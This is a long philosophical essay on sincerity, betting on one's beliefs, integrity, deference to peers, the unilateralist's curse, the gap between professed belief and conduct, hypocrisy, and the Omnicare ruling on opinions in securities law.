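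A better version of the argument is that a speaker should be ready to act on her claim if she were in her hearer's position. The man passes this test, because he would write "O-positive" on the form himself if he were doing the survey. If he learned that the student was really compiling a list of emergency donors, he would have to add that he was going by memory. The householder does less well, because her neighbour faces the same river and is likely to take her inaction as a sign that the barrier isn't worth buying. If she has a private reason for not buying one, she should mention it.

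Hearers can also safely rely on a speaker who doesn't believe what she says. Plakias mentions Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches her class about evolution accurately, although she thinks it is false. Her pupils can safely rely on her lessons because the lessons are well founded. So a speaker's readiness to act on her claim matters most when her hearers can't check the grounds for it and must judge it partly by how she behaves.

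### Correction

A false belief can go uncorrected for years if nobody acts on it. A gardener who says the frosts are over and plants out her tomatoes will soon learn whether she was right. Her brother, who says the same thing but plants nothing, may never notice that he was wrong. People who expect to act on what they say also have a reason to think harder before they say it.

Bets can provide the same correction for people who would otherwise only talk. Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet on the end of the world, writes on Econlib (2016) that he used to think only fools bet. He credits another economist, Robin Hanson, with leading him to think that people who refuse to bet on their beliefs are "knaves". In an Econlib post (2015), he imagines everyone accepting this norm. Anyone who refused to bet large sums on their literal words would be a laughing stock, so supporters of a minimum wage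 could no longer promise that every hard-working American would get a decent wage. They would have to say something like "there's a 70% chance that the gains outweigh the lost jobs".

A well-known dispute about this norm arose during the 2012 American presidential election. Nate Silver, who published election forecasts at the New York Times, gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning. The television host Joe Scarborough considered the race 50-50 and called Silver a joke. According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Silver then offered to bet him $1,000 that Obama would win, and later raised the offer to $2,000, with the money going to the American Red Cross. The Times's public editor rebuked Silver, partly because the bet would help critics who wanted to portray him as partisan.

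The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He argued that a bet costs more to someone who is bluffing than to someone who means what he says, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. Silver didn't have to back Obama, because he should have been willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, and a coin toss could have decided which. Tabarrok even suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, pick the side at random and tell him which it was only after the election. Silver would then have no stake in who won and a strong interest in being accurate.

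This scheme gives a weaker incentive than Tabarrok implies. Suppose the bet is a ticket that pays 1,000 if Obama wins, priced at 1,000 times the probability Silver publishes. If he believes 80% but publishes 90%, the ticket costs 900 and he thinks it is worth 800. He expects to lose 100 if the coin makes him the buyer and to gain 100 if it makes him the seller, so exaggerating costs him nothing on average. It only slightly raises the standard deviation of the result, from 400 to about 412. He would have a much better reason to be accurate if a well-informed opponent could choose the side, because she would make him buy overpriced tickets and sell underpriced ones.

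Betting also favours people who are rich or reckless. As a reader commented below Caplan's 2016 post, willingness to bet depends on how much someone dislikes risk as well as on how confident she is. A millionaire can take an even-money bet of 1,000 when he is barely more than 50% sure, because losing it would hardly matter to him. Someone with savings of 2,000 should refuse the same bet unless she is at least 63% sure, assuming that losing half her savings would be equally bad for her however much she had. People who are certain but wrong will bet most eagerly, because they think they can't lose.

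The economist Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replies in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it would tax false ideas, and would tax thinking aloud only when people refuse to back down after constructive criticism. But the norm has other drawbacks. Dourado notes in *Some points on betting* that well-known writers receive a great many challenges, often belligerent ones. People may also decline a bet for reasons other than fear of losing. One contributor to Econlib, who finds betting distasteful, compares them to a boy whose friends call him a coward for refusing a dare to pull a girl's ponytail, when he may just be kind.

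A more serious problem is that many important claims are never settled clearly enough to decide a bet. No single event will show both sides whether a minimum wage did more good than harm. If commentators had to bet on everything they said, they might talk more about elections and less about whether policies work.

Caplan's best reply to the charge of recklessness is that people should look at long records. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, he admits that a single bet usually shows very little, but points out that he has won 14 out of 14. Reckless people rarely win that many in a row, and someone who chose sides by tossing a coin would win 14 even-money bets in a row about once in 16,000 attempts. The record doesn't show that he knows better than his opponents on most subjects, because he chooses which bets to make. If he accepted only even-money bets that he was 90% likely to win, he would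 have a 23% chance of winning all 14.

The argument from correction is good where claims can be publicly shown to be wrong, but it doesn't require betting money. A commentator who publishes probabilities and records the results gets the same correction without risking her savings. Her refusal to bet is a poor reason to call her dishonest. It would be more suspicious if she wouldn't say what evidence would count against her claim.

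### Integrity

Tabarrok calls it a "time-honored principle of integrity" to put one's money where one's mouth is. On this view, standing by one's convictions is admirable in itself, especially when it requires sacrifice. The philosopher Lynne McFall holds that a person of integrity is willing to bear even the unpleasant consequences of her convictions. Cheshire Calhoun stresses that integrity is also a social virtue, because other people, too, are trying to work out what is worth doing and need someone who will stand by her best judgement in front of them.

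People can have integrity in a bad or mistaken cause. Suppose a father sincerely believes that a safe and useful vaccine is poison. If he lives up to his words, his daughter misses the vaccine, so it is better for her if he complains about it and then takes her to the clinic anyway. Similarly, everyone should hope that a fanatic who believes his neighbours deserve to die does not act on that belief, even if that makes him a hypocrite.

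Calhoun's view gives a partial answer. A person who offers her judgement to others as a contribution to a shared inquiry also has to take their judgement seriously, so integrity includes being willing to change one's mind. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist whose story Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) tell in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, is a good example because he twice changed his conduct to follow his judgement. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United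 States would use the bomb offensively.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. The father may have listened patiently to every doctor in town and still be convinced that the vaccine is poison. His integrity may be a reason to respect him, but not to want him to act on his belief. Integrity makes good beliefs more useful and bad beliefs more dangerous, so its value depends on how reliable a person's convictions are. Someone who knows that her convictions are often wrong, or that equally capable people reject them, may have good reason not to act on them.

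### One's own impression and the combined judgement

In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett imagines a doctor named Holly who is one of fifty treating and studying the same illness. Forty-five of them think drug X works better. Holly and four others have seen the same data and think drug Y does. In earlier disagreements of this kind, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly has no reason to consider herself a better judge than her colleagues, so she should prescribe X, even though Y still looks better to her. She may also be right to spend her research time on Y, because if Y has a reasonable chance of being better, it would be wasteful for all fifty doctors to study X.

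Holly formed an impression by looking at the data herself, and her overall belief also takes her colleagues' opinions into account. *Six Roles for Inclination* shows why a group may need its members' impressions even when the members don't believe those impressions. A team of five answers yes-or-no logic problems by majority vote. Violet is right 90% of the time and the others 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If everyone copies Violet, the team is right 90% of the time. If all five vote for the answers they worked out themselves, it is right about 93% of the time. A player who sees that Violet disagrees with him should think she is probably right, but it may still be better for him to vote for his own answer.

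With these figures, the gain comes entirely from problems where all four other players disagree with Violet. When one player agrees with her, the two sides are equally likely to be right, so one player could copy her without hurting the team's results. But if two players did, Violet's answer would always win, and the team would be back at 90%.

The gap between Holly's impression and her prescriptions is harmless only if she says which of the two she is reporting. *Six Roles for Inclination* gives the example of two equally reliable doctors who reach opposite diagnoses and then compare notes. One always sticks to her opinion, while the other becomes undecided. A patient who hears only their final opinions will in effect count the stubborn doctor's judgement twice and lean towards it, although the two original judgements cancel out. Holly should therefore tell her patients that the data seem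 to her to favour Y, but that most specialists prefer X and she thinks they are probably right. Without the second part, a patient might refuse the better drug. Her colleagues also need to hear the first part, because otherwise they would lose an independent reading of the data.

Barnett applies the same idea to philosophy with the example of Pat, a physicalist, who thinks the mind is entirely physical. Most of her colleagues have become dualists, who think it is not, but the arguments still seem to her to favour physicalism. Since she respects her colleagues' judgement, she would be wiser to bet on dualism. Under Caplan's norm she might look like a knave, because she defends one view and would bet on the other. But she hides nothing if she says that she is reporting how the arguments seem to her and that she wouldn't bet on being right.

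These examples assume that people should become less confident when equally competent people disagree with them. Barnett takes this for granted, but some philosophers reject it. Someone who stays fully confident in her own reading will act on it, so there is no gap between her view and her actions to explain. But Holly would find it hard to justify staying fully confident, because she knows that minorities like hers have usually been wrong.

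### Holding back when others disagree

When one person can act for everybody, it can be dangerous for people to act on their own beliefs, even if they all mean well. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, any one of several scientists might be able to publish a discovery that could help to cure a disease or build a weapon. If each of them estimates the overall benefit and publishes if it seems positive, the discovery will come out even if only the most optimistic of them thinks it should. Armstrong, in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016), starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

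Suppose that publishing would do harm, with a value of −1, and that each scientist's estimate of this value is off by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. One scientist working alone has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one scientist makes this mistake is 58% with five scientists and 97% with twenty, even if none of them is selfish, careless or biased.

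Bostrom and colleagues propose that when any member of a group can act alone, each should be more reluctant to do so. They could demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. Suppose four scientists each estimate the value of publishing a discovery, and such discoveries are as likely to be good as bad, with a typical value about as large as the typical error in an estimate. Measured in units of that error, each scientist should publish only when her estimate is above 1. If the true value is −1, this reduces the chance that somebody publishes from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. The group could also vote and abide by the result. With five scientists and a true value of −1, a majority would wrongly favour publication only about 3% of the time.

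Someone who follows a vote doesn't have to change her mind. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". A scientist can keep saying that the discovery ought to be public while she keeps it to herself. The principle can also favour action, because one person can wrongly block something that everybody else supports. A government that vetoes a United Nations resolution because of its own view of the common good is in the same position as the lone scientist who publishes.

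History seems to provide plenty of evidence against this advice. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the people who could have leaked them presumably thought that nobody should. If Ellsberg had deferred to them, the public would not have learned what the documents contained. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* discusses Bostrom and colleagues' admission that much progress seems to have come from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. One failure was Thomas Austin's release of a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, which he thought could do little harm. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have considered how outsiders would have voted.

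The second reply seems right, and the model helps to explain why. It assumes that people's errors are independent and unbiased. But those with access to the Pentagon Papers had jobs that depended on keeping secrets, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The case for holding back is strongest when the others are well informed, want the same thing and have reached their views separately.

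A person who holds back should tell the others that she still disagrees and is deferring to them. If she keeps quiet, they may take her inaction to mean that she reached their conclusion independently, and become too confident in it. If several people keep quiet, a group could appear unanimous when half its members have doubts. She should also say whether her restraint is permanent or depends on something, such as a later vote. She doesn't have to reveal the discovery to explain her position, and she shouldn't if the disagreement is about whether to reveal it.

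### Arguing for what one does not believe

Barristers and competitive debaters argue for positions they may not believe, and nobody is misled, because everyone knows what their job is. Academic articles are a less clear case. Alexandra Plakias argued in *Publishing without belief* (2019) that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work one doesn't believe. One of her reasons, as Daily Nous reports in *Publishing Philosophy One Doesn’t Believe*, is that a rule requiring philosophers to publish only what they know would favour those with lower standards for knowledge and those who take little notice of disagreement.

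In her later article, Plakias describes Rayna, a careful but insecure student whose supervisor urges her to publish a chapter of her dissertation. Rayna publishes it, and the critical replies destroy what little confidence she had in its argument. She no longer really believes the argument, which happens to be correct, but she keeps defending it because her job depends on doing so. Plakias thinks Rayna's problem is that she doesn't trust her own judgement. Reporting lower confidence wouldn't solve this, because Rayna also doesn't trust herself to judge how confident she should be.

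Critics of publishing without belief worry about authors who have good reason to doubt their own claims. Sarıhan argues in *Problems with publishing philosophical claims we don’t believe* that authors usually doubt their claims because they see some weakness in the evidence. If they defend the claims without mentioning that weakness, they withhold reasons their readers ought to have. Basu, in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, compares the pressure on academics to publish with the pressures on journalists that help spread fake news.

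Will Fleisher proposes a compromise that distinguishes claims meant to provoke debate from claims readers are supposed to accept on trust. A philosopher may defend a theory of free will without believing it, since readers will examine her arguments. But if she summarizes other philosophers' views in an encyclopedia entry, she should believe her summary. One of Fleisher's examples is an author who has read only a few of the papers he describes. Plakias agrees that this author has behaved badly, but says his fault is failing to read the papers. She also objects that the same claim can play both roles. A student may accept on trust that a historical figure was a moral realist, while an expert would want to argue about it.

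That objection shows that Fleisher's line is hard to draw, but an author can often avoid drawing it. If she knows of a flaw in her argument, she can state it, whether or not she adds that she doesn't accept the conclusion. Plakias doubts that cautiously worded papers get as much attention as others, and she may be right, but that is a poor reason for an author not to tell readers about a flaw she has found. Rayna has found no flaw in her chapter, so she can publish it without confessing self-doubt.

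Suppose a philosopher publishes an argument that eating meat is wrong but isn't persuaded by it, and she eats meat. Her conduct is consistent with her beliefs. She owes her readers an accurate account of the evidence, including the reasons she is unconvinced. If someone asks whether she accepts the conclusion, she should say no. She also shouldn't write as though the argument had changed her life, because readers would take that as evidence of its strength.

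### Professing an ideal

A man who gives 3% of his income to charity tells his friends that everyone as well off as he is should give 10%. He may be right, and he may sincerely believe what he says. It would be a pity if people could recommend only standards they already met, because he could then become consistent just by lowering his recommendation to 3%.

People often hold such beliefs partly because they want to be the sort of person who holds them. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel writes that he feels sincere when he says most people are basically good at heart, and that it would be rather sad if he didn't believe it. Wanting to believe something admirable isn't wrong, but it can make a person slow to notice that he doesn't live by it.

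A man who praises generous giving should tell his friends that he gives 3% if they would otherwise assume he gives 10%. That assumption would mislead them about his character and about how hard he has found it to give that much. If he presents 10% as a goal, he should be able to say what he is doing to reach it. Suppose he promises to give one percentage point more each year, which would get him to 10% in seven years. If he is still giving 3% after five years, he can no longer fairly say he is on his way to 10%. He should say that he admires the standard but isn't trying to meet it.

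He may not realise that his behaviour conflicts with his stated belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel notes that a person can endorse a claim with complete sincerity while most of his behaviour conflicts with it. The man can't disclose a gap he hasn't noticed, but his friends may be able to point it out.

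## Is it dishonest to act against a belief one has stated?

Lying is, roughly, asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive somebody. A person who acts against a belief she has stated hasn't lied if she believed it when she stated it. A few more facts about her will often settle whether she believed it. But some people say one thing for years with complete conviction and consistently act as though the opposite were true, and philosophers disagree about what these people believe.

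### Saying one thing and living another

Schwitzgebel describes three such cases in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. In one, Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues forcefully that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised by a clever remark from a black student than from a white one, and her bias affects her grading. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to believe that a black applicant is intelligent than she would for a white applicant. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it, but she can't watch herself every minute, and her efforts sometimes turn into condescension.

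Kaipeng has accepted the Stoic doctrine that death is not bad. He can recite the arguments and finds them compelling, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and he immediately realises that he needs another route. He still drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. He also forgets to leave early, and he persuades his spouse to pick up the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the shop.

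Many mismatches that look like these have a simple explanation. Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, imagines Frances, who has always said that her friend Harry's birthday is on 13 April but does nothing for it this year. If Harry offended her badly a few days earlier, she may think he doesn't deserve a card. A politician who campaigns against bribery but takes bribes isn't puzzling either. She thinks bribes are worth taking, and that she will get away with more of them if people believe she is against corruption. Her conduct fits her beliefs, which her speeches misrepresent. Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben are harder to understand because no hidden motive or change of mind explains what they do.

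### Judgement or conduct

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that such people believe what they say. On their view, belief governs thoughtful responses, while something else produces habits and automatic reactions. Gendler calls this other state "alief". In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) defines a typical alief as a linked idea or image, feeling and readiness to act, which something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets off together. Her best-known example is the Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above the floor. Visitors wouldn't step onto it if they had any doubt that it would hold, but the sight of the drop frightens them and makes them want to retreat.

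Experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin give more examples. People who had just eaten good chocolate fudge were reluctant to eat more of the same fudge shaped like dog faeces. In another study, people saw sugar go into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. They were still reluctant to eat the sugar from the bottle labelled cyanide.

Gendler argues that these people are not lying, deceiving themselves, hedging against a small risk or forgetting what they know. They readily admit that the fudge is harmless. Forgetting also can't explain her own lapse at a meeting in Baltimore, where she borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home. While thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it so that she could put the money away.

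She separates alief from belief mainly because beliefs change when the evidence does. A visitor who learned that the glass had cracked would stop believing that she was safe, but a visitor who was trembling might keep trembling however much she was reassured. Zimmerman argues from how people criticise one another. It would be silly to call Ben ignorant or to try to persuade him that the bridge is closed.

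However, automatic reactions can respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who starts parking in a new place may immediately begin to walk the right way without thinking. He also cites a 2009 study in which Ashby Plant and colleagues claimed that implicit prejudice against black people fell dramatically after long exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Considered judgements can also fail to respond to evidence. Juliet's belief in equality is part of her politics, and she might be very slow to give it up if the evidence turned against it.

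Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, gives the example of Rich, who says there is nothing wrong with eating meat. He keeps saying so however much people tell him about the cruelty of slaughterhouses, but he would stop saying so if he visited one. Careful reflection doesn't always make people more accurate. Marley-Payne describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting a result did worse than experts who just predicted it.

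Zimmerman's argument isn't decisive either, because Ben himself might say afterwards that he had stupidly thought the bridge was open. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, doubts that alief is needed, since ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's examples. Someone might refuse the fudge just because she doesn't want to put anything that looks like that in her mouth. But it is hard to find an ordinary desire that would explain Juliet's surprise at her black students' good essays.

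David Hunter takes the opposite view, that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's aims if it were true. On this account, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, although she judges this to be false. Hunter compares such a person to a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. The view has some appeal because Juliet's grading affects her students, and she spends little of her time arguing about race.

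But hardly anyone would say, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, and that belief is false." Juliet also argues for equality and recoils from openly racist remarks, and it is not clear why her grading should count towards what she believes when these actions should not. People also hide their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. To distinguish her from a loyal Stalinist, we have to consider what she would say if it were safe to speak.

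### Shifting and conflicting beliefs

People may believe different things at different times. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, suggests that Kaipeng's credence that death is bad might be 0.1 when he is out of danger and 0.9 when he thinks he is about to die. If so, Kaipeng reports his belief accurately in the barracks and acts on a different one in battle. This shift may well be irrational, since being close to death is hardly evidence that death is bad, but Rowbottom is only trying to explain why Kaipeng trembles.

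A change of mood could have the same effect as new information. When a child is born, Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, feels certain that God exists, but he finds the idea foolish when the church gossips invade his house.

Schwitzgebel objects that this view cannot describe Juliet's overall attitude. She must believe something about race even while mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. She can also have both attitudes at once, for example when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

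Rowbottom has a good answer to the first objection. Juliet's credence might change only when she meets or imagines someone who isn't white, and stay the same the rest of the time, including on the lawn. He is less convincing about the essay. He suggests that Juliet may be mistaken about how confident she is, or that her credence may go up and down too fast for her to notice. If credences can change that fast, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. Rowbottom claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in such cases. Shifting seems to fit Kaipeng and Antonio better than Juliet, who is biased even while she is thinking about equality.

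Brie Gertler seems to hold that someone like Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. This would explain why her arguments and her reactions are both so stable. One might also think that sincerely affirming something is enough for believing it, and that steadily reacting as if it were true is too. But anyone told that Juliet believes both things would have to ask when she acts on each, and once they knew that, saying that she has two contradictory beliefs would add little.

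Tumulty's deeper objection is to the assumption, which Gendler and Hunter also make, that if Juliet falls short of one attitude, she must fully have another that explains the failure. She may still be trying to become an egalitarian.

### Partial belief

Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is somewhere between believing in racial equality and not believing in it. He compares her to a woman called Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Neither "yes" nor "no" would be quite right if someone asked whether Villia is honest, so they would need to hear about the exception. Believing in racial equality similarly consists of many tendencies to speak, act, feel and draw conclusions, and Juliet has only some of them.

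A short answer may still be good enough for some purposes. If the organiser of a debate wants to know which side Juliet will take, we can tell him that she believes in equality. If a black student asks another student whether to take Juliet's class, it would be fair to answer that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people.

Ben is the hardest case for this view because it seems obvious that he knows the bridge is closed. His spouse might well say so when he forgets to leave early. Most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it, but Schwitzgebel disagrees. He thinks knowledge is a capacity and belief a tendency, so Ben can know that the bridge is closed without fully believing it. That is a lot to accept in order to treat Ben like Juliet. It may be better to say that Ben believes the bridge is closed but forgets to use that belief when he gets into the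 car.

*Alief or belief?* argues that the right description depends on the case, so a description that fits someone with a phobia of heights might not fit a visitor who merely hesitates on the glass. This seems sensible, since Juliet's bias affects what she concludes about one student after another, while Ben's mistake ends as soon as he sees the bridge.

In a later paper, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel argues on practical grounds for a more demanding notion of belief. His main example is Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as well-paid ones. Daniel corners a man who clears tables at a diner and tells him that this work is just as valuable as writing philosophy, but it sounds false to both of them. He steps aside for well-dressed people in hallways. In a shop, he would think it rude if a shabbily dressed customer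 interrupted a well-dressed one, but he would hardly notice the reverse.

Schwitzgebel thinks the ordinary meaning of "believe" doesn't settle whether Daniel believes what he says, so philosophers can choose how to use the word. In his view, they should keep such an important word for what matters most, which is how a person generally lives. He also thinks philosophy should be about people's whole lives and not just the opinions they would endorse. And he wants to discourage complacency. If feeling sincere were enough for belief, Daniel could credit himself with an admirable conviction without ever looking at how he treats waiters.

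Daniel may become defensive if people tell him he doesn't really believe in equal respect. They might do more good by saying that of course he believes in it, and then pointing out how he acts. Schwitzgebel says the evidence is not clear enough to show which approach works better. Wang Yangming, a sixteenth-century Chinese philosopher, held that someone who really knew how to treat his parents would treat them that way, and he gave no credit for knowing what is right and failing to do it. Schwitzgebel is less strict, and suggests that heartfelt judgements might earn half or a quarter of the credit.

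Schwitzgebel makes a strong case for paying attention to conduct, but a diner who asks whether Daniel is lying only wants to know what he took to be true when he spoke. Schwitzgebel suggests calling this a "judgment", and whether someone is sincere depends on their judgment in this sense.

### What sincerity requires

Juliet is sincere when she argues for racial equality, despite how she grades, because she means what she says. So sincerity can't require full belief if fully believing something requires living by it. In a note, Schwitzgebel mentions that sincerity might require only judging something to be true. If so, Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben are all sincere, whichever of the five accounts of their beliefs is correct.

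Whether a person is being dishonest also depends on exactly what they say. Juliet isn't lying when she says "All races are equally intelligent," which is a claim about the world. But if she says "I treat all my students alike" while knowing that she grades black students more harshly, she is lying about her own behavior.

Schwitzgebel notes that people talk about beliefs both to report what someone would say and to explain or predict what he does. "I believe that all races are equal" can be a claim about either. If someone asks Daniel in a political argument whether he believes that low-paid workers deserve equal respect, he should just say yes, because "It's complicated" would suggest that he doubted the principle. But if his grandmother has seen how he treated a waiter and asks whether he *really* believes it, she is asking about his conduct, and a plain yes would mislead her.

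A person may need to mention her conduct even when nobody doubts her sincerity. If a black student asks Juliet whether he can expect fair marks, she should tell him that she has noticed a bias in her grading and what she is doing about it, such as marking essays without seeing the names. Telling him only what she thinks about race and intelligence would not be enough. Similarly, if Kaipeng's captain wants someone calm to guard the gate, Kaipeng can truthfully say that death isn't bad, but he ought to add that he trembled in the last battle.

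Several philosophers, including Robert Brandom and Richard Moran, think that a person who sincerely states a belief also commits herself to acting on it. This helps to explain why Daniel's grandmother can reproach him even though he hasn't lied. He has told her what he believes, so she can fairly expect him to try to act on it.

### Four combinations of sincerity and consistency

A person can be sincere without being consistent, or the reverse, because sincerity depends on what she judges to be true and consistency depends on what she does.

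| | Example | Has the speaker lied? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere and consistent | An investor recommends a share she thinks is cheap, and buys some herself. | No |
| Sincere but inconsistent | An investor recommends a share she thinks is cheap, then forgets to buy it or loses her nerve. | No |
| Insincere and inconsistent | A promoter praises a share he thinks is worthless while he sells his own. | Yes, and his sales may give him away |
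| Insincere but consistent | An impostor says he is a doctor, wears a white coat and treats patients. | Yes, and his conduct helps him to deceive people |

Suppose a promoter praises a share he privately thinks is bad, then sells his own holding. He lies when he praises the share, and his praise would be just as much a lie if a contract prevented him from selling for six months. The sale itself is not a lie. If his customers find out about it, it shows them what he really thinks.

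Even then they can't be certain. A sincere promoter might sell because he needs money for a house, or because too much of his wealth is in one company. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20% chance that the promoter is lying. If a liar would sell 90% of the time and a sincere promoter 15% of the time, a sale should raise her estimate to 60%. She now has good reason not to trust him, but there is still a 40% chance that he meant what he said.

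A promoter with an innocent reason for selling should tell his customers about the sale, since they are likely to assume he is keeping his shares.

People learn even less about the impostor's honesty from his conduct, because he chooses it to match his story. Suppose his neighbours think there is a 5% chance that he isn't a doctor. If 99% of real doctors and 95% of impostors would behave like doctors for a month, a month of such behaviour lowers the neighbours' suspicion only to 4.8%. They would learn far more by looking him up in the medical register. If it lists 99% of real doctors and only 1% of impostors, finding his name there would lower the chance of fraud to about 0.05%.

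### Honesty beyond sincerity

A person can deceive others without saying anything false. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams gives the example of a woman who tells you that someone has been opening your mail. She opened it herself, so her statement is true, but you naturally take her to mean somebody else. Williams thinks it is a mistake to focus so much on the exact words people assert that we overlook this way of abusing trust. The promoter could deceive his customers in the same way by telling them, truthfully, that the company's sales had doubled, while selling his shares because he knew that its main factory was about to close.

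Williams distinguishes two virtues of truthfulness. Sincerity is saying what one believes, and accuracy is taking the trouble to get one's beliefs right. People need accuracy about themselves too. If Daniel says that he treats everyone with equal respect but has never wondered whether it is true, he may be sincere. But he could easily have found out by asking people who have served him, such as waiters, and he has probably avoided doing so because he likes his opinion of himself.

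Williams also thinks people's minds are often less settled than their words suggest, and that talking to others who rely on what they say helps to settle them. Daniel's best hope may be that his friends take him at his word and remind him of it when he is rude to a waiter. He may then come to live by what he now only says.

Christian Miller offers a broader account of honesty in his 2021 book of that name. On his view, an honest person is reliably disposed, for good reasons, not to intentionally distort the facts as she sees them. The impostor in the white coat is therefore dishonest even on days when he says nothing, because he wears the coat to give people a false impression. Ben distorts nothing by driving to the wrong bridge, and neither does an investor who loses her nerve. Miller's account also applies to cheating and stealing, so people can be dishonest in what they do. But acting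 against a stated belief is dishonest on this account only if the person means to misrepresent something by the act, or hides the act in order to mislead.

Honesty can also require someone to correct an earlier statement even when her actions are consistent with her current belief. The householder whose estimate of the flood risk has fallen from 30% to 3% can consistently leave her doors unprotected. But if she knows her neighbour is about to buy a barrier because of her old estimate, an honest person in her place would tell him she has changed her mind.

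### Hypocrisy

A manager who is often late reprimands his staff for lateness. If he slips in by the back door so that they think he is punctual, he is deceiving them. But if he makes no secret of his lateness and gets angry only about theirs, most people would still call him a hypocrite, even though he has misled nobody.

R. Jay Wallace explains what is wrong with this in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010). Everyone has an interest in avoiding blame because it is unpleasant. The manager protects himself from it while exposing his staff to it for the same fault, as if his interests mattered more than theirs. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller reach a similar view in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). They argue that a hypocrite is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking a rule, without any good reason for the difference. He thereby rejects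 the equality that gives people the right to blame one another, so he loses the right to blame anyone else for breaking that rule.

On both accounts, the manager is at fault because he is unfair, not simply because his conduct doesn't match his words. If he judged himself as harshly as he judges his staff and still kept oversleeping, he would be weak but not a hypocrite in this sense. Juliet would be a hypocrite if she condemned her colleagues for racial bias and excused her own. She can avoid this while she is still biased, as long as she judges herself by the same standard.

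Daniela Dover is more sympathetic to critics who share the faults they criticise. *The Walk and the Talk* (2019) challenges the common belief that people shouldn't criticise others for wrongs they have committed themselves. She thinks this belief is attractive partly because people tend to see criticism as a punishment or a lesson, when it can also be part of a conversation between equals. A father who smokes may have excellent reasons for telling his daughter to stop. The daughter can fairly point out that he smokes too, but that doesn't answer his reasons, and he may know better than most people how hard it will be for her to quit later.

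These accounts are more compatible than they may seem. Wallace, Fritz and Daniel Miller are mainly concerned with blame, whereas the father can advise his daughter without blaming her. Their objection would apply to him if he got furious about her smoking and then lit a cigarette.

### Opinions in law

American courts have had to decide when a company that states an opinion has said something false. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors before a share sale that it believed its contracts obeyed the law. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued as well. They relied on a law that makes a company liable for untrue statements of important facts in the document it files before selling shares to the public. Buyers who sue under this law don't have to prove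 that the company meant to deceive them.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival sells one with a higher resolution, her statement is false. If she says only that she *believes* her televisions have the highest resolution, and she does believe it, her statement is still true. But anyone who says "I believe" also asserts as fact that she holds the belief, so if she doesn't hold it, she has said something false about herself.

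The pension funds hadn't argued that Omnicare disbelieved its own opinion, so they couldn't win on that ground. But the Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. An investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful will usually assume that it has made a proper inquiry. She would be misled if the company had never consulted a lawyer or had ignored its lawyers' advice. The funds alleged that a lawyer had warned Omnicare about one of its contracts, and the Court sent the case back for lower courts to consider whether the company had left out facts that made its opinion misleading.

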